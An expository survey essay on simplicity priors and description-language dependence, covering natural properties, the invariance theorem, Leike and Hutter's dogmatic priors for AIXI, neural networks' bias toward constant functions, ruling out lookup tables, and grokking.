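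The drawback of this answer is that it requires a distinction between natural and unnatural properties that is simply part of the world. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work for a Theory of Universals*, point out that many philosophers who like the best-system view because it avoids mysterious causal powers find Lewis's distinction no less mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a more sceptical view, on which people mistake their own interests and purposes for differences in the world. Gómez Sánchez argues against treating naturalness as a basic fact. In the distinction's favour, Bhogal notes in *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness* that Lewis also used it to explain induction, causation and reference.

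Eddon and Meacham examine several ways to do without it. One is to use the speaker's own language. But then, if Aristotle and Newton had different vocabularies, they could not disagree about the laws. Each would be talking about the laws relative to his own language, much as two people in different cities can both be right about the weather "here".

Another proposal is to use the language of present-day science for every possible world. Future scientists will probably have different concepts, so on this proposal they would be likely to get the laws wrong, even though we expect them to do better than us. Letting an idealised scientific community choose the language seems to avoid this problem, but its choice would depend on the laws of nature, so defining the laws this way may be circular.

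A more relaxed approach accepts that laws exist only relative to a language. Every truth is then a law relative to a language that contains F, and no language is privileged. Causation and many other notions depend on laws, so they would become relative too.

Eddon and Meacham favour an approach, found in the work of Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer, that considers how useful a theory is to people. Loewer objects that "everything is F" explains nothing and that nobody can extract scientifically interesting information from it. Hoefer understands simplicity itself partly as ease of use for creatures like us. This is close in spirit to Hutter's rule, because it counts the work of getting predictions out of a theory against it. But it assumes that human standards of explanation and usefulness may help to determine what the laws are, which is the kind of dependence Lewis wanted to avoid.

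A forum post, *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, proposes a way to favor simpler theories without measuring the length of any sentence. It divides the prior probability equally among broad theories about what exists, then divides each theory's share among its specific versions. Suppose there are only two theories, one with 10 versions and the other with 1,000. Each version of the first gets a probability of 1/20 and each version of the second gets 1/2,000, so a version of the less flexible theory starts out 100 times as probable.

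The advantage depends on how we sort the theories. If we treat the two as branches of one broader theory and divide its probability equally, all 1,010 versions get the same share. The post acknowledges this difficulty with the example of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems, which could count as two theories or as two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. "Everything is F" would even do well if it counted as a broad theory, because its only version would get the theory's whole share. The proposal therefore needs something like Lewis's natural properties to determine which theories get a share.

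### The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

Hutter's rule measures everything in bits of program, which leaves the computer itself uncounted. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem. Suppose U and V are two universal computers, and someone writes an interpreter for V that runs on U and is c bits long. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. Therefore

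$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

for every string x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite limit.

Therefore, if one hypothesis is shorter than another by a large enough margin, it stays shorter when we change computers. For example, a hypothesis that is 526 bits shorter than another on U is also shorter on V if the two interpreters together take fewer than 526 bits.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the interpreters, however. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a simple example. Toss a coin a million times and call the result s. Then take an ordinary universal computer and modify it as follows:

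- If the input is 0, the new computer prints s.
- If the input is 1 followed by a program, the new computer runs that program exactly as the ordinary one would.

The new computer is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it. But s has a probability of more than one half on the new computer, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary one. An interpreter for the ordinary computer takes only one bit on the new one, while an interpreter for the new computer takes about a million bits on the ordinary one, because it has to include s. The input 0 plays the same role as Lewis's F, because it is a very short name for something that takes a million bits to spell out.

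*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves in general that, for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, some universal language ranks them in whatever order we like. This remains true after any finite amount of data, so no sample is large enough to protect against a language chosen afterwards. For the same reason, the theorem that simplicity cannot separate an agent's goals from its biases has to assume a "reasonable" language.

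Fixing the computer in advance is enough for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, the total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A badly chosen computer adds a limited number of mistakes, and after that the predictions are right. With the modified computer above, someone who expected s would change their mind at the first bit that didn't match s.

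### When a bad prior controls what an agent does

An agent that has to act doesn't have this protection. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

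Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments, ξ, for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. This still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as a universal prior.

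While the agent follows π, each observation is equally probable under ν and ξ, so the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. It therefore expects a value of less than 0.01 from departing from π, and it will obey for as long as it expects more than that from following π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

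The agent might be entirely wrong about hell, but it would have to disobey to find out. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly, but it need not learn anything about actions it never takes, so the guarantee for prediction doesn't extend to choosing actions.

The effect can be severe even in simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and π gets only every third bit right. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. If it chooses between slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something. The threat stops working only if the agent cares only about the next reward.

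Allowing only computers that have short interpreters in both directions would exclude Müller's modified computer, but not every dogmatic one. According to Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic computer can imitate the ordinary one with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary computer, the policy π and the number ε. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, so both interpreters can be short. Leike and Hutter also point out that the test needs a reference computer to measure the interpreters against, so we would still have to choose one.

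They construct a different failure for an agent that cares only about its first m actions, each of which is 0 or 1. Their computer uses the first m bits of every program to decide which of the agent's actions to flip. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected rewards and every policy is optimal. This computer is easier to dismiss as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

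These results also affect how researchers measure an agent's intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed using the agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy can score within ε of the maximum if we choose the right computer, so even a policy of doing nothing can get a nearly perfect score. AIXI can score close to zero if its designer and its examiner use different computers.

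Pareto optimality, another standard for agents, does not depend on the choice of computer, but every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy's action at the first point where the two differ and punishes the rival's, so no rival can do at least as well in every environment.

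The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by acting optimally under its prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whichever computer is used to define the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

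Exploration assumes that the agent can try things without lasting harm. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It could also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, where even the best policy may get very little reward, so the agent's shortfall would be small. The problem is much less serious in a world where no mistake is permanent. An earlier theorem of Hutter's shows that, in one class of such environments, an ordinary Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible without extra exploration.

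### The search for a privileged computer

Müller tried to remove the choice of computer. He reasoned that contrived computers are hard to imitate. When a universal computer reads random bits one at a time, after each bit it behaves like another computer that is waiting for the rest of its input. His modified computer, for example, turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1. Repeating this step, and keeping only the computers that are still universal, gives a random walk from one universal computer to another.

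If the walk converged, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each computer, presumably more at natural ones. We could use these shares as weights to average a string's probability over all universal computers, without having to choose one.

Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle down. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the i-th computer turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that a walk starting at the first computer has at least a 28 per cent chance of following the chain forever and never returning.

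The walk does settle into stable probabilities for some smaller collections of computers. In one of them, a particular sequence of input bits resets every computer to the same starting machine. But somebody has to choose the sequence and the starting machine, and different choices give different probabilities.

No collection of computers can be the uniquely natural one, because we can always rename the outputs. If we apply any computable one-to-one pairing of strings to everything the computers print, the renamed collection works just as well as the original, with the probabilities moved to the new strings. In Müller's example, a physicist describing a box of gas as a string of bits can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and nothing about the gas makes one order correct. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will run into this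 ambiguity, including attempts quite different from his own.

Muhlstein reaches a similar conclusion, noting that each universal language is the simplest one when it is used to describe all the others. He still thinks learning is possible. On his account, people choose a language or a family of models based on what they, their culture and their evolutionary ancestors have already learned, and they correct it with further experience. A prior is then a first guess shaped by past problems, and how well it works depends on whether the new problem resembles them.

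## When does a classifier prefer a constant answer?

The designers of a neural network choose its description language, often without thinking of it that way. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and if we draw the parameters at random, some functions from inputs to outputs come up far more often than others. These frequencies form a prior over functions, much as coin flips fed to a universal computer give Solomonoff's prior over strings. In most designs that researchers have studied, constant functions, which give every input the same answer, are among the most probable.

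### A perceptron with random weights

The clearest case is the perceptron, a network with a single output unit. It multiplies each of its n inputs, which are 0 or 1, by a number called a weight, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Seven inputs can form 2^7 = 128 patterns, so there are 2^128 Boolean functions, or ways to assign a 0 or 1 to every pattern. A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of them.

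Let T be the number of patterns for which the perceptron outputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved that every possible value of T is equally likely:

$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \ldots, 2^n - 1$$

The theorem assumes that the weights come from a continuous distribution in which each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the others are. T can't reach 2^n because the all-zeros pattern always gives a total of zero.

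Only one function has T = 0, so for seven inputs the all-zero function has probability 1/128. This is easy to check, since a perceptron outputs 0 everywhere exactly when all seven weights are negative. A uniform choice among Boolean functions would give the same function a probability of 2^(−128), about 2.7 × 10^36 times smaller.

For other values of T, the 1/128 probability is split among several functions. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one pattern, so their average probability is 1/896 each. The middle values of T have the most functions. With five inputs, at least 370 functions output 1 for exactly half the patterns, so each has an average probability of at most 1/11,840, compared with 1/32 for the all-zero function.

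The proof draws each weight in two steps, first its size and then its sign. For given sizes, all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each gives a different T. Let A be the sum of the positive weights. Take any input pattern and flip every input that has a positive weight. Let s be the sum of the sizes of the weights whose inputs are now 1. The weighted sum for the original pattern is A − s, so the perceptron outputs 1 exactly when s is less than A.

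Across all the input patterns, the flipped patterns pick out every subset of the weights once, so T is the number of subsets in which the weights' sizes add up to less than A. The 2^n subset sums are almost certainly all different, and A is one of them, so T is A's rank among them, counting from zero. For example, two weights of sizes 1 and 2 have subset sums 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the four patterns of signs give T = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

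The classifier also prefers some balanced answers. With five normally distributed weights, "copy the last input", which outputs 1 for half the patterns, comes up about ten times as often as the average function that outputs 1 for half of them.

The input encoding also matters. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite patterns always get opposite answers, so a constant function is impossible. Adding a random threshold to the total makes constant functions possible again. As the typical size of the threshold grows, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half.

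### How extra layers strengthen the preference

Larger networks pass their inputs through layers of units before the output. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its total if that total is positive and zero otherwise. Mingard and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks without thresholds, adding a ReLU layer never makes the outputs more balanced on average and usually makes them more lopsided.

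This happens because a ReLU's output is never negative, so the lists of numbers that a layer produces for different inputs point in roughly similar directions. If two inputs have a correlation of 0, their lists have a correlation of about 0.32 after one random layer and 0.49 after two. A random output unit gives both inputs the same answer with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between their lists. This probability is 50 per cent for the original inputs, 60 per cent after one layer and 66 per cent after two. After enough layers, the lists for all inputs are nearly parallel, so a random network nearly always computes one of the two constant functions.

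A similar effect occurs in transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained models and recorded which token, or piece of text, each model ranked as most likely to come next. One model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens ranked the same token first for 10.2 per cent of the sequences. With different random starting weights, a different token ranked first most often. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model's design. In a small model based on LLaMA-2, no token ever ranked first for more than 0.09 per cent of the sequences.

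Some designs remove the preference. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias faded as they added layers to networks with large random weights and tanh units, which treat positive and negative totals symmetrically.

### Simple functions in general

Constant functions are the extreme case of a broader pattern. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, applied a general bound to the probability that random parameters produce a function f:

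$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as a measure of how well the function's list of outputs compresses. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f.

Likely outcomes have short codes, so if the network has a short description, any function it often produces must also have one. But a function with a short description need not be produced often. The bound would still hold if every function were equally rare, so it shows that any bias must favor functions with short descriptions, but not that such a bias exists.

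The evidence for a bias toward simple functions comes from sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion random settings of a network with seven inputs and two layers of 40 ReLUs, and all the functions that came up often were simple. They also tested a larger image network on 1,000 photographs and found that a function's probability correlated closely with its simplicity.

A constant is the most likely single function, but most random networks need not be constant. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In ordinary networks, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two trends cancel and each level of complexity has a similar total probability. When they used tanh units and much larger random weights, the simplest functions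 were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, so random networks nearly always computed a complex one.

### When five positives are too few

A two-part code gives a rough idea of how much data it takes to displace a constant answer. Suppose 5 patients in a sample of 100 have a rare disease. The hypothesis "always negative" takes almost no bits to state, but the second part of the code must list the exceptions. Stating how many there are takes about 7 bits (log₂ 101), and identifying which five of the 100 patients they are takes about 26 more, because there are 75,287,520 possible sets, for a total of about 33 bits. If a rule that identifies all five patients correctly takes more than 33 bits to state, a learner that chooses the shortest code will prefer the constant answer, even if the rule is true.

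More data from the same source change the result, because the list of exceptions grows while the rule stays the same length:

| Patients | Positives | "Always negative" plus exceptions | A true rule of 60 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 33 bits | 60 bits |
| 200 | 10 | 62 bits | 60 bits |
| 1,000 | 50 | 292 bits | 60 bits |

When one answer is much more common than the other (class imbalance), a constant answer with a list of exceptions remains the shortest description for longer as data accumulates. If half of the 100 patients had the disease, listing them would take about 103 bits, so the 60-bit rule would already be shorter.

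When the signal is weak, a classifier needs even more data before it prefers a rule to a constant answer. Suppose half of all patients have a symptom, and 8 per cent of those with it have the disease, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Using the symptom saves only about 0.015 bits per patient compared with predicting the overall rate of 5 per cent for everyone. A rule that takes 60 bits to state would need about 4,100 patients to save as many bits as it adds.

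Even then, "always negative" would remain the most accurate yes-or-no answer however much data the classifier had, because 92 per cent of patients with the symptom are healthy. The constant answer is degenerate here because a doctor can't use it to identify patients at higher risk, as they could with a model that reports probabilities.

A common remedy is to reweight the sample so that the rare class counts for more. If each positive counts 19 times, the weighted error of "always negative" rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, a reweighted classifier would flag the 500 with the symptom, catching 40 of the 50 cases but also raising 460 false alarms. This is sensible if missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but anyone who wants the true risks has to undo the weighting.

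However, reweighting does not make the 60-bit rule preferable in the sample of 100. "Always negative, except these five patients" makes no errors on the sample, so it takes 33 bits whatever the weights. Reweighting rules out the bare constant but adds no information about what the five patients have in common, and a network flexible enough to memorise them can fit the reweighted sample by doing so. Memorising more positives would take more bits.

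A preference for the common answer can also help. In preliminary experiments, Mingard and colleagues (2019) shifted the output threshold of untrained networks, then trained them to separate one class of handwritten characters from all the others. Shifts towards the common answer tended to improve accuracy on new images, although the best shift varied between networks. The effect of these shifts on detecting the rare class was less clear.

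### What training selects

The prior at initialisation describes networks that have seen no data. Training then selects among the functions, and a single counterexample is enough to rule out a constant if the network must fit every training label. Averaged over samples of m examples, the probability of ending up with f is roughly proportional to

$$P(f)\,(1 - \varepsilon(f))^m$$

where ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs for which f is wrong. If 5 per cent of cases are positive, "always negative" fits a sample of 20 perfectly 36 per cent of the time, but a sample of 100 only 0.6 per cent of the time. After that, the prior matters mainly for how the network treats inputs outside the sample.

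This calculation assumes that training picks among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce errors. Mingard and colleagues (2025) compared the two on functions of seven inputs and found close agreement. When they trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns, the most frequent function was typically simpler than the true one. With more training data, the learned functions were mostly about as complex as the true one. They acknowledge that gradient descent adds useful biases of its own, which may matter more in large language models.

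Gradient descent can also lead a network to a constant answer regardless of its random start. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed that networks first learn the best constant, which for squared error is the average label, and later learn to tell inputs apart. In the disease example, a network at this stage would give every patient a risk of 5 per cent. They proved this for simple linear networks with adjustable thresholds, under certain symmetry conditions. Every example contributes to a threshold's updates, so the network learns what the examples have in common fastest.

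In image networks without thresholds, similarities between the images had the same effect, which disappeared when the researchers placed each class of image in a separate part of a larger picture. People who spent three days learning a similar task showed signs of the same early phase. Stopping training too soon can therefore leave a classifier with a constant answer even when the data are sufficient to rule it out.

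A network's initial constant answer may be quite different from the average label. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes how untrained classifiers can assign most inputs to one class even when the data are not biased toward any class. Training normally corrects this, but not always easily. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) found that two loss functions designed for mislabelled data can fail to move the network away from its initial predictions.

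Li and colleagues could tell apart language models that differed only in their random initialization, even after extensive training. But a faint statistical trace of the initialization is enough to identify a model, so this doesn't mean that the trained models still favour a constant answer.

### When simplicity gets in the way

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested where a preference for simplicity helps by having an algorithm redesign the units of small networks for each task. They measured complexity by how much a network's output changes along a straight line between two training examples, so a constant function has zero complexity. For image classification, the redesigned units were barely better than ReLUs and often resembled units already in common use.

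The results were different for tables of data, where a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no tests. Redesigned units closed the gap by making it easier for networks to learn sharper changes in output. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLUs already worked well on some of them.

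Teney and colleagues also trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When the digit no longer matched the label, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Redesigned units made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

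## When is a lookup table the simplest explanation, and how can it be ruled out?

A lookup table is a data-forcing hypothesis written as a program that stores each input with its output and retrieves the match. It can be the shortest explanation when there are few cases to cover. The list of five patients that beat a true rule in a sample of 100 was a small lookup table.

### Tables grow and rules don't

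On a clock face, counting starts again from zero after the last hour. With two hours, 0 and 1, there are only four possible sums, and a lookup table of the answers is just the four bits 0110. Hardly any program for addition could be shorter. With 113 hours, there are 12,769 sums. At about 6.8 bits per answer, the table takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 113" still fits in one line of code.

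In an example from Yang and colleagues, a learner must accept strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the learner sees only strings of up to four digits, just 01 and 0011 qualify, and listing those two can be shorter than describing how to compare the blocks. But the list wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same kind. Among strings of up to 100 digits, 50 qualify, and listing them takes 2,550 digits, so the general rule would be shorter.

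### How many correct answers rule out a table

A lookup table can give the same outputs as a rule on any finite set of inputs. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows that the length of the program can distinguish the two, even if nobody can inspect the program's code.

Suppose a program gives the right output for n different inputs. If it is a table, it has 2n entries, one for each input and one for each output. It can save space by storing a short codeword in place of each string, with a separate routine to translate the codewords back. Let ℓᵢ be the length of the codeword for the i-th distinct string, and nᵢ the number of times that string appears in the table. The program has to detect where one codeword ends and the next begins, which is possible only if the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality:

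$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

Short codewords are therefore scarce. A one-bit codeword uses up half of the total, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter.

The length of the table is the sum of nᵢℓᵢ. Minimising it under the Kraft inequality gives each string a share of the total, 2^(−ℓᵢ), equal to its share of the table, nᵢ/2n. The best codeword length is then log₂(2n/nᵢ), and the shortest table has length

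$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{2n}{n_i} = 2n\,H$$

where H is the entropy of the entries, or the average number of bits per entry. If all the entries are different, this becomes 2n log₂(2n).

For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program gives the right output for 502 inputs, and no string occurs twice among the inputs and outputs. A table would have 1,004 entries and need about 10,011 bits, so by this bound the program can't be a pure table. With 501 pairs, the bound is about 9,989 bits and a table could still fit. For a million-bit program, Harwood calculates that about 31,500 pairs are enough to rule out a pure table.

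The bound strongly favors tables in one way, because it leaves out the routine that translates codewords back into strings. Harwood imagines testing whether a program adds one to its input, using 100 inputs that are each a billion bits long. The inputs and outputs take 200 billion bits to write in full, but the bound is only about 1,530 bits.

Harwood calls this a hard bound, but it is too low for some tables because the calculation assumes that inputs and outputs share one code. A table that alternates between inputs and outputs can use a separate code for each, since the position shows which comes next. Each code then needs only 502 codewords, which shortens the table to 1,004 × log₂ 502, or about 9,007 bits. Ruling out this kind of table takes 550 pairs. If the inputs follow a standard order, a table could store only the outputs, and ruling it out would take about 1,000 pairs. The threshold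 therefore depends on what counts as a table, but in every version the table eventually becomes longer than any fixed program as pairs are added.

The choice of test inputs also affects the original bound. If half of the 502 answers are "yes" and half are "no", two very short codewords cover all the outputs, and the bound falls to about 6,010 bits. Harwood recommends choosing inputs that should lead to many different outputs.

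### Programs that are partly tables

Readers of Harwood's post questioned whether the line between tables and calculation is clear. One commenter described a hybrid that reduces its input to a remainder and then looks up the answer. Harwood agreed that hybrids exist, such as a program that works out the last digit of a number and looks up that digit's square in a table of ten entries. He counts this as really computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every input.

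Another commenter pointed out that a table could use hashing to convert any input, even an unfamiliar one, into a row number and return that row's contents instead of an error. A small table could then answer many more questions correctly than it has rows. The commenter suggested counting different outputs instead of tested pairs, and Harwood agreed that this count limits any attempt to rule out tables anywhere in a program. For 502 different outputs, the bound falls to about 4,500 bits.

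A program might also contain only a test for correct answers and try every possible answer until one passes. Harwood replied that a program can't test whether an answer equals f(x) without first calculating f(x). The commenter responded that it can be possible to check an answer without having a direct way to find it, as when someone tries values in an equation they can't solve. The commenter is right, but such a program isn't a counterexample to the bound, because it stores no pairs and so isn't a table. The bound rules out a lookup table but doesn't identify the mechanism the program actually uses. It also can't establish that the program computes the intended function, since a different function may agree with it on every tested input.

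The same discussion raised the question of why it matters whether a program is a lookup table, if calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood accepted that there is no interesting difference when the table covers every possible input. But a language model can receive far more sentences than it could store, so a table small enough to fit in the model would give wrong outputs for some of them. Knowing that a program isn't a table therefore helps predict what it will do with untried inputs, which is why Harwood hopes that limits on length can help reveal whether a system has the structure of an agent.

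### How much a neural network can store

Neural networks can act as lookup tables. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) traces its way of measuring memorisation to two papers from 2017. Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit labels assigned at random. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by storing them. Arpit and colleagues found that making a network larger speeds up fitting, and that the speed-up is greater on noisy data than on real data. Networks that can memorise random labels could also learn to generalise from real ones, so a network that is able to memorise a data set will not necessarily do so.

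In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) adapted the random-data experiment to measure capacity. They trained language models on increasing amounts of random strings until the models could store no more. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

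A language model can be too small to be a lookup table of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, the model could not store it all, although it could still contain many passages word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models memorised details of individual samples until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored fewer such details and learned more reusable patterns.

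### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Memorisation can also give way to a rule late in a single training run, a switch researchers call grokking. Power and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, using only some of the possible sums. The networks soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Much later, when there was almost no training error left to correct, their accuracy on the other sums rose to 100 per cent.

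Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the network switches because the general rule becomes the cheaper way to get the same answers. Their training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ is the list of parameters and ‖θ‖, its norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second term is called weight decay, and α sets its strength. Even when every training answer is right, a network can reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this usually requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalises.

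The network may contain one circuit, or internal mechanism, that memorises the examples and another that applies a general procedure. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller weight norm. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

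Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation in which two fixed tables stood in for the circuits. The simulation produced grokking when the general circuit was more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the general circuit less efficient, test performance never improved. When the simulation learned both circuits at the same speed, test performance improved from the start.

The size argument also applies when size is measured by parameter norm instead of bits. Each new training example increases the norm needed for memorising, but not the norm needed for the general circuit, which already handles the example. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of data, below which memorising needs the smaller norm and above which the general circuit does.

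"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested the prediction on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger parameter norm to reach a given level of confidence as the number of examples grew, while networks that relied on the general circuit did not. The results varied widely between random initialisations, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

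The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain amount of data, test accuracy dropped sharply to almost zero, which they called ungrokking. Changing the strength of the weight decay didn't move this threshold. The theory had predicted this too, because the strength of the weight decay doesn't affect which circuit has the smaller norm.

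Near the critical amount of training data, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture, though the theory did not require this. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums. At least 6 clearly settled at a middling accuracy after a delay, including one that reached 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

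Norm is a rough substitute for description length, because a network with small parameters can still store a lot of information in their later decimal places. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured length more directly in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They rounded the parameters and simplified the network's matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. On four kinds of clock arithmetic, the compressed size rose while networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without weight decay or any similar penalty never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

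Compressing the raw parameters showed almost none of this, because random digits left over from the starting values and from training made up most of the file. Even the best compressed sizes were too large for the standard guarantee to usefully bound accuracy on new cases. The measurements therefore support the link between generalising and shorter descriptions, but the descriptions found are too long to rule out a lookup table by Harwood's method.

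### What later experiments changed

The main gap in the efficiency account was that it didn't explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argued that their experiments refute explanations based on weight decay or shrinking norms.

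Researchers first trained a network to add and subtract on a clock with 113 hours until it generalised. They then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on a clock with 107 hours, a method called distillation. Trained on only 20 per cent of the possible sums, the second network generalised even without weight decay and while the norm of its weights was growing. Without distillation, it still failed to generalise after 30,000 training steps.

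This shows that a network can reach the general rule without a falling norm. It is weaker evidence against a critical amount of data, because the first network's probabilities contain information about the rule that ordinary labels don't. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30 per cent of the sums without distillation, the networks generalised within 15,000 steps only with weight decay. They put the critical amount at about 25 per cent of the sums, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised with 16 per cent or less after far longer training. The longer training may explain part of the difference.

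Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the norm by controlling it. They first recorded the norm at which a network normally generalises. Then they trained identical copies while holding the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of that value. The copies generalised at every norm they tried, but the time they took grew roughly as

$$T \propto e^{7.5\,\rho}$$

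Raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value therefore doubled the waiting time. In a network with an attention layer, the same change multiplied it by about 4.5. The norm no longer controlled the waiting time in networks with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals.

If an experiment stops too early, a long delay can look like a failure to generalise. The result fits the efficiency account, because the more efficient circuit gives the lower loss at any fixed norm. It conflicts with the idea that a network must shrink to a particular norm before it can generalise.

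An earlier paper from the same group, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), argues that a delay can occur only if the memorising solution has the larger norm. In its test case, sparse parity (deciding whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are 1), the memorising solution had the smaller norm, and none of 15 runs showed a delay. Truong and colleagues did observe grokking on sparse parity, so the outcome may depend on the experimental setup. They also cite work in which networks grokked because training penalised properties other than norm, such as the complexity of their matrices. Norm is probably only one of several penalised properties that can favour the general circuit.

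Song and Ye asked how large a network must be to memorise the training answers before it generalises. They found that networks with much more capacity than they needed to store those answers still generalised immediately. For division on a clock with 113 hours, with half of the possible examples used for training, the answers take about 43,000 bits. The networks stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, so if memorisation began as soon as the answers fit, it would begin at about 55,000 parameters.

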